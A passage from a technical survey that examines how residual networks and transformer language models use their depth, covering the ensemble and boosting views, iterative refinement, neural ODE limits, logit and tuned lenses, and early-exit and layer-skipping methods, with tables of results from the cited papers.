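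The number of paths does not fit that reading well. A 14-layer network has six blocks of ten functions each. Functions in the same block don't feed each other, so the gradient can only skip a block or go through one of its ten functions. That makes $11^6$ paths, or about 1.8 million, not the $2^{60}$ that Abdi and Nahavandi get by counting every subset of the 60 functions. The 110-layer ResNet has about ten billion times as many. If paths were the members of the ensemble, the 14-layer network should have been less accurate. The two networks' similar results fit better with their total number of functions, which is 60 in the 14-layer network and 54 in the ResNet.

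A second set of experiments compared networks with four functions per block to deeper ones with about as many weights:

| Weights | Deep network | Error (%) | Four functions per block | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 million | 24 layers | 7.75 | 8 layers | 9.28 |
| 1.0 million | 68 layers | 6.27 | 20 layers | 6.31 |
| 1.7 million | 110 layers | 6.02 | 30 layers | 5.89 |

Extra width made up for reduced depth down to about 20 layers. At eight layers, with only three blocks in sequence, the network did clearly worse, which suggests that the task needs chains of several blocks.

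### Boosting

Boosting builds an ensemble whose members do depend on each other. It trains weak classifiers one after another, each concentrating on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong, and adds up their scores. Huang, Ash and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Deep ResNet Blocks Sequentially using Boosting Theory*, describe ResNets in this way. They attach a temporary linear classifier to the stream before each block $t$ and call its score $o_t$. The weak classifier for that block is the change in the score from before the block to after it, with scale factors $\alpha_t$:

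$$h_t = \alpha_{t+1} o_{t+1} - \alpha_t o_t$$

Adding up these changes cancels everything except the final score. If the scores are 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and all scale factors are 1, the changes of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 add up to 0.9. This happens for any sequence of scores, including those of a plain network, so the cancellation alone cannot show that ResNets are ensembles.

If every block improves the score's agreement with the correct labels by at least a certain fraction, measured by $\gamma$, and successive scores meet a further condition on their correlation, the training error after $T$ blocks is at most $e^{-T\gamma^2/2}$. For 25 blocks and $\gamma = 0.5$, the bound is 4.4%. Skip connections make improvement easier because each block starts from the output of the blocks before it. The bound applies to networks trained one block at a time with the BoostResNet algorithm, not to ResNets trained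 in the usual way.

Furong Huang and colleagues also compared a 50-layer ResNet of 25 blocks with a real boosted ensemble. For the ensemble, they used 25 such blocks as separate weak classifiers, each with its own output layer, and combined them with AdaBoost, a standard boosting algorithm. They tested accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | SVHN (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
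|---|---|---|
| ResNet, all blocks together | 96.8 | 90.0 |
| ResNet, one block at a time | 93.8 | 82.1 |
| ResNet, one at a time, then all together | 96.8 | 88.1 |
| AdaBoost ensemble of 25 blocks | 92.3 | 87.1 |

The jointly trained ResNet beat the real ensemble by 4.5 points on SVHN and 2.9 on CIFAR-10. The ResNet received more gradient updates, though Huang and colleagues trained each member of the ensemble until it stopped improving. Stacking the blocks and training them together appears to provide a benefit that combining their separate predictions does not.

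### Which sense of "ensemble" survives

A residual network is an ensemble only in a loose sense. Its final vector is a sum of many overlapping contributions, and the network can often lose some of them without changing its answer. When the updates are small, terms with one or two blocks make up most of that sum. Unlike the members of an ordinary ensemble, the paths share weights and are trained together, and in the forward direction they don't have outputs of their own.

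Recent work on language models finds limited redundancy of this kind. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) examines sequences of layers that are enough for a model to retrieve a fact. The paper joins the early part of one such sequence to the later part of another and tests whether the model still produces the right answer. At least one hybrid worked for only 35.4% of prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and 32.8% in Qwen3 8B. Sometimes one layer in the first sequence performed the same function as several in the other.

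## What does it mean for layers to refine an estimate step by step?

The ensemble view doesn't explain why the blocks after a deleted one still do something useful, even though their inputs are unlike those they received in training. Greff and colleagues proposed an explanation they call unrolled iterative estimation, in which neighbouring blocks all work on the same description of the input. The first block in a group makes a rough estimate of each feature, and the following blocks improve it. If a block is missing, the next one starts from a worse estimate, but each position in the vector still represents the same feature.

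In a ResNet, such a group is a stage, a run of blocks between two changes of image resolution. Greff and colleagues expect the level of abstraction to stay the same within a stage and to jump between stages. They give the example of a filter in the first stage of a 50-layer ResNet. In the first block, the nine image patches that activated it most were six bright reflections and three light sources. In later blocks, eight of the nine were reflections.

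### The same feature in every block

Write $a^k$ for the value of one feature after block $k$ of a stage, and $A$ for the value it is heading towards. Both depend on the input. Greff and colleagues require the estimate to be right on average over all inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}[a^k - A] = 0$$

The same holds for the previous block, and subtracting one condition from the other gives $\mathbb{E}[a^k - a^{k-1}] = 0$. Writing the new value as the old one plus a change, $a^k = a^{k-1} + F$, gives the residual block, and the condition becomes $\mathbb{E}[F] = 0$, so updates must average to zero over the data. Batch normalization encourages this. The condition describes what a residual network's updates should look like, but it doesn't single out residual networks, because any layer's output equals its input plus some difference.

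Highway networks follow from also requiring that the error vary as little as possible. Suppose the old estimate has an error variance of 1, and a new, independent estimate has an error variance of 4. The best mixture gives the new estimate a weight of 0.2, which lowers the error variance to 0.8. Even a poor new estimate helps if its weight is small, which fits the practice of starting the gates near 0.

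To test the idea, Greff and colleagues ran 5,000 validation images through a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet and measured the estimation error after each block. In the first three of the network's four stages, the mean error was close to zero. The standard deviation of the error fell from block to block within each stage, as it should if the blocks refine an estimate. The last stage, which has three blocks, fit this idea poorly because its estimates were too low on average. Greff and colleagues thought this stage was probably a weak link in the architecture, but it could also be computing something new.

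Both measurements are weak tests. A feature that detects dogs in one block and cars in the next has a mean error of zero if its average value stays the same. The falling standard deviation is also hard to interpret, because nobody can observe the true target $A$. The obvious substitute is the stage's final output, but the distance to that output shrinks even if the updates are random. With six independent updates of variance 1, the standard deviation of the remaining distance is 2.2 after the first update, 1.7 after the third and 1 after the fifth.

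Greff and colleagues also found a task on which plain addition did badly. They compared versions of a small language model by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Perplexity was 79.1 with two gated highway layers, 91.3 with four residual layers, and 92.6 with ordinary layers. They suggest that the task requires replacing some features completely, depending on other features such as the type of word.

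### Steps that lower the loss

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, defined refinement by the loss instead. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss that results from applying the network's final classifier directly to the vector $h$, and $\nabla\mathcal{L}(h)$ its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A small update changes the loss by roughly its dot product with the gradient:

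$$\mathcal{L}\big(h_l + f_l(h_l)\big) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_l) + f_l(h_l) \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}(h_l)$$

Applying this to every block from $i$ onwards gives the loss at the end of the network:

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{l=i}^{L-1} f_l(h_l) \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}(h_l)$$

Training lowers the left-hand side, and it can do so by making the dot products negative. It therefore favours updates that point at least partly against the gradient. Each block then does something like a step of gradient descent on the vector for one input, rather than on the network's weights.

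For example, take a two-class classifier that uses the two entries of $h$ as its logits. If $h = (1, 2)$ and the first class is correct, the network gives that class a probability of 0.269, so the loss is $-\ln 0.269$, or 1.313. The gradient of the loss with respect to $h$ is $(-0.731, 0.731)$. If a block adds the update $(0.2, -0.1)$, the dot product is $-0.219$, which predicts a new loss of 1.094. The true loss at $(1.2, 1.9)$ is 1.103. The argument only works for small updates like this one. For an update ten times as long, the formula predicts a loss of $-0.88$, which is impossible because this loss can't be negative, and the true loss is 0.127.

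The formula also constrains only the sum, so one block can raise the loss if a later block uses its output to lower the loss by more. If small updates reduce the loss overall, the dot products must be negative on average, whatever the blocks are computing. Negative values are therefore necessary for this kind of refinement but only weak evidence for it.

Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each block's update and the gradient in four ResNet designs trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It was consistently negative, especially in later blocks. They also measured each block's relative contribution, the length of its update divided by the length of its input. In the two designs without convolutions on the skip route, the first block's update was up to twice as long as its input, while later updates were much smaller. Removing the first block from these networks was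 catastrophic. The contrast was milder in a 110-layer ResNet and a wide ResNet, which both had convolutions on the skip route where the resolution changes. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that early blocks build new representations when nothing else in the network does, and that later blocks mostly refine them.

A transformer does not change resolution. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) points out that its residual stream keeps the same coordinates from the first layer to the last, so in principle the whole network could be a single stage. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeats the gradient test on Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers. In every layer, the cosine similarity was negative at least 95% of the time. It was far more negative than expected by chance, but its magnitude never exceeded 0.05.

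The square of the cosine gives the share of an update's squared length that lies along the gradient. At 0.05 that share is 0.25%, so although these layers reliably lower the loss, at least 99.75% of each update's squared length has no first-order effect on it. Some misalignment is inevitable, because the gradient depends on the correct next token, which the model doesn't know. But the rest of the update could also hold information for later layers, including intermediate results of a longer computation.

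### Borderline images, extra steps and shared blocks

If late blocks only make small corrections, they should mainly affect images that the network classifies with low confidence. Jastrzębski and colleagues called an image borderline if a change of less than 10% in probability would switch the prediction to or from the correct class. They followed such images through the last five blocks of the 110-layer ResNet. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the next block corrected a significant share of the borderline images. These corrections came with a higher loss on images that the network already classified correctly. The last block increased the loss on the test set as a whole.

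They then ran the last block 20 extra times. A truly iterative procedure applies the same function at each step, so it should still work with extra steps. The extra steps made the activations explode, so they scaled down the block's output. With this scaling, the updates kept pointing against the gradient at every extra step, and accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%. There were only about 51 such images, so the gain was about five images in a test set of 10,000. The loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.0010 on training images but rose on test images.

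Refinement also suggests that blocks could share weights. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained 110-layer networks in which a single block, applied repeatedly, replaced all the blocks from the fifth onwards in each stage. At first, activations and gradients exploded when training began, and the networks had higher error than unshared ones on both training and new images. Repeating the same block causes the explosion. If a block stretches some direction by a factor of 1.5, ten passes stretch it by a factor of 58, whereas ten different random blocks would mostly stretch different directions.

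The remedy was to give each pass its own batch normalization, with separate statistics and scale factors that started at 0.1. The test errors were then:

| Network | Weights | CIFAR-10 error (%) | CIFAR-100 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 layers, unshared | 0.57 million | 6.99 | 29.66 |
| 110 layers, shared | 0.57 million | 6.62 | 29.94 |
| 182 layers, shared | 0.58 million | 6.97 | 29.33 |
| 110 layers, unshared | 1.73 million | 6.13 | 27.54 |

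Repeating a block gave a small gain at best over a network with the same number of weights but no sharing. At 110 layers, separate blocks did better than a repeated block by 2.4 percentage points on CIFAR-100, so they must learn something that one repeated block can't. Later researchers built looped transformers on the same idea of reusing layers.

### Layers as steps along a continuous path

If the refinements are small and regular enough, depth can play the role of time. A differential equation $dh/ds = \varphi(h, s)$ gives the velocity of a vector $h$ at each time $s$. The simplest way to solve it on a computer, Euler's method, divides the time from 0 to 1 into $N$ steps and adds the velocity times $1/N$ at each one:

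$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \frac{1}{N} f_l(h_l)$$

This is a residual network with its updates scaled by $1/N$. For $dh/ds = h$ with a starting value of 1, the exact answer at $s = 1$ is $e$, about 2.718. Four steps give 2.441, and 16 steps give 2.638. On this reading, a deeper network follows the same path in finer steps. Neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs) are models that learn the velocity function directly.

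It is always possible to draw some smooth curve through the states of a network, so the resemblance in form proves little. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, asked when the network stays close to the solution of an equation whose velocity matches its blocks. They proved that the distance between the two is at most

$$\frac{e^K - 1}{2K} \cdot \frac{C_N}{N}$$

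Here $K$ limits how strongly the velocity depends on $h$, and $C_N$ is the fastest rate at which the velocity changes along a path. If $C_N$ stays bounded, the distance shrinks as $1/N$. But if neighbouring blocks differ by a fixed amount, the velocity must change by that amount within a time of $1/N$, so $C_N$ grows in proportion to $N$ and extra depth doesn't help. The reading therefore requires blocks that change smoothly with depth, so that neighbours become more alike as the network gets deeper.

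One of the paper's counterexamples has weights that alternate between 1 and −1, with each block computing the square of its weight. Each of the $N$ blocks adds $1/N$, so the network moves its input by 1. A continuous version that interpolates between consecutive weights passes through 0 each time, which lowers its average velocity to 1/3. The two outputs therefore differ by 2/3 at any depth.

Smooth differential equations also can't do everything a residual network can. Two solutions that start at different points never meet, so on a line the points 1 and −1 can't swap places. A single residual block with $f(h) = -2h$ swaps them. Sander and colleagues trained a 300-layer ResNet whose paths cross like this.

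Their proof that training keeps the blocks smooth covers only linear blocks, with a small initial loss and neighbouring weights that start within about $1/N$ of each other. Under these conditions, neighbouring blocks receive nearly the same gradient and stay close. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) also links trained networks to ordinary differential equations, but Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, points out that proofs of this kind need weights to be tied across layers at the start, which they aren't in practice. According to *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022), the usual independent random weights and a scaling of $1/\sqrt{N}$ lead instead to a stochastic differential equation, which includes random noise.

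The weights of trained networks often fail the smoothness requirement. In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) trained fully connected networks with up to 10,321 layers. With tanh, a smooth activation function, the weights did become a smooth function of depth after rescaling. With ReLU they stayed jagged, and removing the jagged part raised the training loss about tenfold, so that part mattered to what the network had learned. Convolutional networks with up to 121 blocks, trained on CIFAR-10, fitted neither an ordinary nor a stochastic differential equation. None of the three cases matched the standard assumptions behind neural ODEs.

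Sander and colleagues tried using the idea to save memory during training by recomputing each block's input from its output. The method failed on a 101-layer ImageNet ResNet, where they applied it to a stage of 23 blocks. It worked with 100 blocks per stage, starting from a network with shared weights, and raised ImageNet accuracy from 73.1% to 75.1%. However, their analysis shows that the method needs only small updates, not smooth weights, so its success does not show that a network follows a smooth path.

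Recent proofs avoid the smoothness requirement by averaging over blocks. Chizat showed that when blocks start with independent random weights and their updates are scaled by $1/N$, the many blocks within a short stretch of depth act like random samples of one velocity, so their average changes smoothly even if individual blocks differ greatly. With $M$ units in each block, the distance from the continuous path is of order $1/N + 1/\sqrt{NM}$, where the second term is the sampling error. *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (Chaintron, Chizat and Maass, 2026) extended the result to networks whose vectors also grow longer, and identified the limit as ordinary gradient descent on a single continuous model.

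The final prediction can be closer to this limit than the network's internal vectors are, because only errors in a few directions reach the output. *Outputs Converge Faster than Hidden States in Trained Deep ResNets* (Gibson and Reisinger, 2026) proves this for convex losses. For 100 blocks with 1,000 units each and vectors of length 1,000, the error bounds are about 0.11 for the internal vectors and 0.02 for the output, ignoring constant factors. These proofs cover a fixed number of training steps and need the $1/N$ scaling, which an ordinary ResNet doesn't have.

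### Can experiments tell refinement from an ensemble?

Both accounts fit the experiments with deleted, shuffled and randomly dropped blocks. In the ensemble account, the network tolerates these changes because enough paths survive, while in the refinement account it does so because the remaining blocks still receive a usable estimate. A prediction that improves steadily with depth also fits both accounts, since the partial sums of an ensemble improve as members are added.

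Iterative refinement differs from an ensemble in that later blocks respond to the errors of earlier ones. Suppose four blocks each make an independent guess at a number, 12, 8, 11 and 9, and add a quarter of it to the total. The result is 10. An error of 0.5 added after the first block remains in the final total. Now suppose each block instead applies Newton's method for the square root of 2, replacing $h$ by $(h + 2/h)/2$. Starting from 1, the values are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. If an error turns the 1.5 into 2, the next two values are 1.5 and 1.4167, so two steps remove almost all of the error. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) accordingly counts self-repair, in which later layers of a transformer correct or reduce the errors of earlier ones, as support for iterative inference.

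Another test is how fast loss falls with depth. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares smooth step-by-step dynamics with an ensemble in which each layer attempts the whole transformation and the errors partly cancel. In the ensemble, averaging $N$ layers with independent errors leaves a typical error proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it falls as $1/N$. On a smooth path, each of the $N$ steps has an error of about $1/N^2$. If these errors are independent, they add up to about $1/N^{1.5}$, and the loss falls as $1/N^3$.

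Small residual networks trained to imitate a 128-block one behaved as predicted. The exponent approached 3 late in training when the target's blocks were all identical, which makes its path smooth, and stayed near 1 when they had independent weights. For language models, Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 results from DeepMind's Chinchilla models and got an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. They also found that the updates of neighbouring layers in Pythia-410m were only weakly correlated in direction, whereas on a smooth path they should be similar. They concluded that averaging is the more likely explanation for most layers.

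This is better evidence against a smooth path than against refinement in general. Gradient descent also takes successive steps at right angles if each step goes as far as it can before the loss starts to rise again. The exponent is ambiguous too, because the networks imitating a smooth target also showed an exponent near 1 early in training, and language models may not train long enough to get past that phase. Liu and colleagues also allow that groups of layers may have different functions, with averaging happening within each group.

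## At which layer does a language model settle on its next word, and can it stop there?

If the layers of a language model refine one estimate, the next word should be readable from the residual stream before the last layer. Stopping there would save computation, but it is safe only if the remaining layers would leave the word unchanged and later tokens do not depend on what those layers would have added to the stream.

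### Reading a middle layer with the logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied a language model's final step, normalization followed by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, to the vectors between layers and called the method the logit lens:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)$$

To use the lens, a researcher runs the model on a text, takes the stream at one token partway through the layers, applies the formula and lists the tokens with the highest logits. The model itself adds all the remaining updates to $h_l$ before computing its output, so the lens shows what the model would predict if the later layers added nothing.

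The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers. Its earliest layers gave nonsense or simple guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the model's final top guess was usually already among the leading candidates. After "GPT-3, an aut", a middle layer completed the word as "autoreceptor" and later layers completed it as "autoregressive". After "model with 175", the top guess was first "million" and then a comma, though the text continued with "billion".

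The lens can also miss information that is present. One test text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low in the lens's output until the very last layers. The model must have carried the information needed to copy the word, but in a form that the lens doesn't show.

nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why the method works at all. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the stream's coordinates as they are. Training also usually penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which favours many small changes over one large one: a single weight of 1 costs 1, but ten weights of 0.1 cost only 0.1 in total. Neither reason guarantees that a middle layer uses the same coordinates as the last one.

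### Why the logit lens misreads early layers

How well the method works depends heavily on the model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that it produces nothing interpretable in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token is often the one the model has just read, which is rarely a plausible next word.

The lens's predictions can be systematically biased even where they look sensible. The paper compared the lens's average probabilities over a large body of text with those of the model's actual output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits. Between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ greatly in size, it was only 0.0068 bits.

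One cause of the lens's errors is that later updates don't average to zero. Suppose a vocabulary has two words, "cat" and "dog", and the stream's two entries are their logits. Halfway through, the stream is $(2, 1)$, so the lens gives "cat" a probability of 73%. If the later layers add $(0, 3)$ for every text, the final stream is $(2, 4)$ and "dog" has a probability of 88%. The lens picks the wrong word for every text where this constant shift changes which logit is larger.

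The other cause is that the stream's coordinates drift across layers. The same feature can lie in different directions at different depths, and a few entries vary far more than the rest. In Pythia 12B, two such outliers appear at layer 4. The unembedding is fitted to the last layer, so its predictions are less reliable at layers whose statistics differ more from the last layer's.

### The tuned lens and gradual convergence

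The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a small translator for each layer, made up of a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

In the example, $b_l = (0, 3)$ would restore the missing shift, and $A_l$ could swap the two entries back if a layer stored them in reverse order. Training keeps the language model fixed and adjusts each translator to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final output. Because the target is the model's output rather than the true next word, training doesn't push the translator to learn facts about language that the model hasn't learned.

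The paper trained translators for models with up to 20 billion parameters. The translators' predictions were better and far less biased than those of the logit lens, and improved from layer to layer until they matched the final output. A translator trained for one layer worked almost as well on neighbouring layers, so nearby layers must represent the prediction in similar ways.

A trained probe might still use information that the model ignores. To check this, the paper searched layer 18 of Pythia 410M for the directions that most affected the lens, then erased each one from the stream and let the model continue. Directions that affected the lens more also tended to affect the model more, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

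The improvement with depth is an average over many tokens, so it doesn't show that each prediction develops gradually. The average would be just as smooth if the right word appeared in a single jump for every token, but at different layers. The translator also contributes to the prediction. In Pythia 6.9B, each matrix has about 17 million weights, so a word readable through the tuned lens isn't necessarily one the model could output at that layer unaided.

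### Early guesses and later revisions

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, gave four models, the largest being Llama 3 8B, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and used the tuned lens to follow their predictions from layer to layer. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, one of the ten most common tokens ranked first for more than 75% of passages, though these tokens made up only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of these early predictions. When a token from outside the 1,000 most common ranked first after the first layer, the final prediction was almost always different.

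Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". When a layer has little context to work with, a common word such as "the" is the safest guess. However, the guess may come from the lens, because a translator trained to match the final output should fall back on word frequencies wherever the stream contains little information. They retrained the lens with the influence of "the" on the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers, so a simple training bias is unlikely. But the logit lens finds mostly rare tokens in the same layers, which they attribute to the logit lens being unreliable there. The firmer conclusion is that early layers contain little readable information about the next word, whether or not the model uses "the" as a provisional answer.

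The number of layers needed varies a great deal with the kind of token. In Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers, these are the approximate average layers at which the finally predicted token first ranked first:

| Predicted token | Layer |
|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | 20 |
| First token of a three-token fact | 27 |
| Second token of the fact | 20 |
| Third token of the fact | 12 |

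For example, once the model has produced "New York" as the location of the Statue of Liberty, predicting "City" takes little further computation. The early figure for determiners calls for some caution, because a lens that defaults to common words will often be right by accident when the answer is "the". But Gupta and colleagues also measured the layer after which a token's rank stops changing, and found a similar pattern.

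This variation is also related to difficulty. For Pythia 12B, the tuned lens paper counted how many layers it took before the top answer to a test question stopped changing. Questions that needed more layers tended to be ones the model had learned later in training, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.66 on eleven tasks. This does not establish whether harder problems in general use more layers.

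### One answer, layer by layer

Gupta and colleagues printed the leading candidates for one question in which Llama 3 8B had to label a text as "positive" or "negative". The model numbers its 32 layers from 0 to 31:

| Layers | Leading candidates |
|---|---|
| 6 | "neighborhood" |
| 7–14 | a line break |
| 15 | "289" |
| 17 | a line break, with "love" second |
| 18 | "neutral" in second place |
| 19–28 | "positive", with "neutral" second in layers 27 and 28 |
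| 29 | "positive", with "negative" second |

No candidate before layer 17 resembles an answer. The candidates then become words about sentiment, and later a permitted label. "Neutral" was still in second place at layer 28, although it was not one of the options. In Pythia 6.9B, "positive" leads on average until the last layer, whichever label is correct, so a lead at layer 19 doesn't establish that the model has settled on a label. The early lead may be a default that later layers have yet to adjust to the text.

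An experiment that used no lens supports dividing the process into finding the options and choosing between them. The researchers ran Pythia 6.9B on a sentiment question and then on a multiple-choice exam question, and copied the stream vector from the first run into the second at the same layer. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. When they copied it at a later layer, the model answered the exam question with "positive" or "negative". By that depth, the stream determined which kind of answer the remaining layers would produce.

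### The order in which candidates become fixed

A prediction "saturates" at the layer after which its top token no longer changes. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024), Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues studied what the layers after that point do. They applied the logit lens to 60,000 tokens of news text in the largest GPT-2 and found that the top-ranked token tended to become fixed first, then the second-ranked, and so on down to the fifth. In one case, "toy" settled in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46.

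Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model determines one rank at a time and switches abruptly to the next. A simple classifier, given only the residual stream, identified which rank the model had reached with 91% accuracy, where chance was 20%. In another test, the model predicted "artist" at two positions in the same text, but the prediction became fixed at layer 25 in one and layer 40 in the other. When they copied the first position's vector after layer 25 into the second position's run, "artist" became fixed there from layer 26. They argue that such sharp transitions challenge the idea of gradual refinement.

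Their control experiment weakens this argument. A GPT-2 with random, untrained weights also fixed its candidates roughly in order, down to the fourth, even though it can't have learned a series of tasks. A simpler explanation is that the leading candidates are further apart in score. If the scores follow an exponential distribution, the average gap between first and second place is twice the gap between second and third, and three times the gap between third and fourth. Small updates swap close neighbours more easily, so lower ranks would keep changing for longer even if every layer made only minor adjustments. The copying test fits both accounts, because the copied vector already had "artist" in the lead.

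The later layers still matter after the top word is fixed. Chatbots usually pick words at random according to their probabilities, so the lower ranks affect the text. When the top prediction was wrong, the second-ranked token was right 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, but only 17% of the time if it settled only at the last layer. A model that stopped as soon as its top word was fixed would often do so before the order of the alternatives had settled.

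### Early exit as an algorithm

The idea of letting a network decide how long to compute is older than language models of this kind. In 2016, Alex Graves proposed adaptive computation time for recurrent networks, which learned when to stop processing each input. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, known as CALM, developed early exit for text generation. For each new token, the procedure is:

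1. Run the next layer.
2. Compute a confidence score between 0 and 1 from the current vector.
3. If the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$, output the top token at this layer and stop. Otherwise return to step 1, and after the last layer output its prediction.

"Confident Adaptive Language Modeling" tests three confidence scores. The simplest is the gap between the two highest probabilities. Suppose the threshold is 0.8. If the top two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.30 after one layer, the gap is 0.25 and the model continues. If they are 0.93 and 0.03 after the next layer, the gap is 0.90 and the model stops. This score takes a lot of computation because it applies the unembedding at every layer. In the largest GPT-2, the unembedding has 80 million weights, while each layer has about 31 million. The other two scores take less computation. One is the cosine similarity between a layer's input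 and output, and the other comes from a small classifier trained to predict whether the layer's top word already matches the final layer's.

A mistake early in a text can affect everything after it, so CALM starts with a stricter threshold and relaxes it as the text grows. For a text of at most $N$ tokens, the threshold at token $t$ is

$$0.9\,\lambda + 0.1\,e^{-\tau t/N}$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\tau = 4$, the threshold falls from 0.82 to about 0.72. CALM sets $\lambda$ using sample texts so that quality loss stays within a chosen tolerance with, for example, 95% probability. Schuster and colleagues reported speedups of up to three times on summarization, translation and question answering. They had trained every layer of their models to predict the next token, which is partly why the words could be read from early layers.

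### What later tokens need from skipped layers

Stopping early causes a problem for later tokens. In each layer, attention turns every token's vector into a key and a value. A later token compares its query with the earlier keys and draws most on the values whose keys match best. If one token stops after layer 12 of 32, it has no key or value in the remaining 20 layers, so a later token that goes through all 32 cannot attend to it in those layers.

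*River-LLM* (Shen and Zou, 2026) describes four existing remedies. The model can run the skipped layers later when a token needs them, which loses much of the saving. It can require each token to stop no later than the one before, which rules out many exits. It can hide the token from attention in the layers it skipped, which harms quality. Or it can copy the token's last vector to each skipped layer and compute only a key and a value there.

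CALM used the last method, and its tests are the most direct evidence that skipping layers for one token does little harm to later ones. In an 8-layer model that summarized news articles, Schuster and colleagues stopped the computation for each token at the first layer whose top word matched the final layer's. This is an oracle test, because a working system wouldn't know the final layer's top word in advance. The model used an average of 1.53 layers per token and scored 38.24 for overlap with reference summaries, compared with 38.32 for the full model. Copying the keys and values themselves, instead of recomputing them with each layer's own weights, lowered the score to 23.02.

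This result may not carry over to current models. The summarizer had a separate encoder that processed the whole article at full depth, and it stopped early only when generating the summary. A chatbot has no such encoder, so it can access the text it has read and its own earlier reasoning only through the keys and values of the same layers that generate its next word. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) points to a larger drop in performance in a model that repeats its layers. With two passes per new token, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 74.9% when earlier tokens had also stopped after two passes and 85.3% when they had completed all four.

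### From stopping to skipping

Two designs from 2024 avoid part of the problem. LayerSkip uses only the first layers to draft several tokens, then has the full model check them together. A wrong draft wastes time but doesn't change the output, and the check fills in the missing keys and values. In Mixture-of-Depths, a small router at each layer sends some tokens through the layer and lets the others pass along the residual connection. A token can therefore skip a middle layer and still use the last one.

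Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *What Layers When*, replaced the router's yes-or-no decision with a gate, much like those of highway networks. Their method, GateSkip, multiplies each sublayer's output $o_l$ by numbers between 0 and 1 before adding it to the stream:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + g_l(h_l) \odot o_l$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Training rewards small gate values as well as good predictions. When the model runs, it ranks the tokens at each sublayer by their average gate value and skips the lowest, for example the lowest 15% to save 15% of the computation. Skipped tokens take their keys and values from the layer below. This method failed in CALM, but here the model is trained with skipped layers.

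The paper reports that GateSkip saves up to 15% of the computation while keeping more than 90% of its accuracy on reasoning tasks. The 90% is relative to the gated model without skipping. With Llama 3.2 1B, that model's average accuracy was 23.5%, and it fell to 22.1% when skipping saved 15% of the computation. The same model without gates scored 31.0%, so most of the loss came from adding the gates. Random skipping of 15% reduced accuracy to 1.7%, which shows that the gates find tokens that can skip a layer.

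Larger models lost less accuracy on these tasks. Llama 3.1 8B went from 57.3% without skipping to 55.0% with 15% saved and 53.6% with 25% saved. But on multiple-choice tests, its accuracy fell from 62.8% to 44.2% with 15% saved. One possible reason is that Laitenberger and colleagues trained the models for the reasoning tasks on practice questions from the same two datasets, but used general web text for the multiple-choice tests. Skipping also saved less time than computation. With the 1B model, skipping half the tokens took only 14% less time than skipping 5%.

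The gates had high values at punctuation and at the marker that opens a text. This is compatible with the finding that punctuation is easy to predict, because the model predicts a comma at the position before it. The gate acts at the comma's own position, where the model predicts the next word and which later tokens may draw information from.

### Newer models leave less to skip

Results from 2026 suggest that early exit works less well in newer models. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, gave six models an oracle test without any extra training. A token stopped at the first layer whose logits, read with the logit lens, were similar enough to the final ones. For each model, they chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while losing no more than about 5% accuracy. The table gives the average share of layers skipped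 on GSM8K and on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions:

| Model | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69 | 2.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10 | 0.62 |
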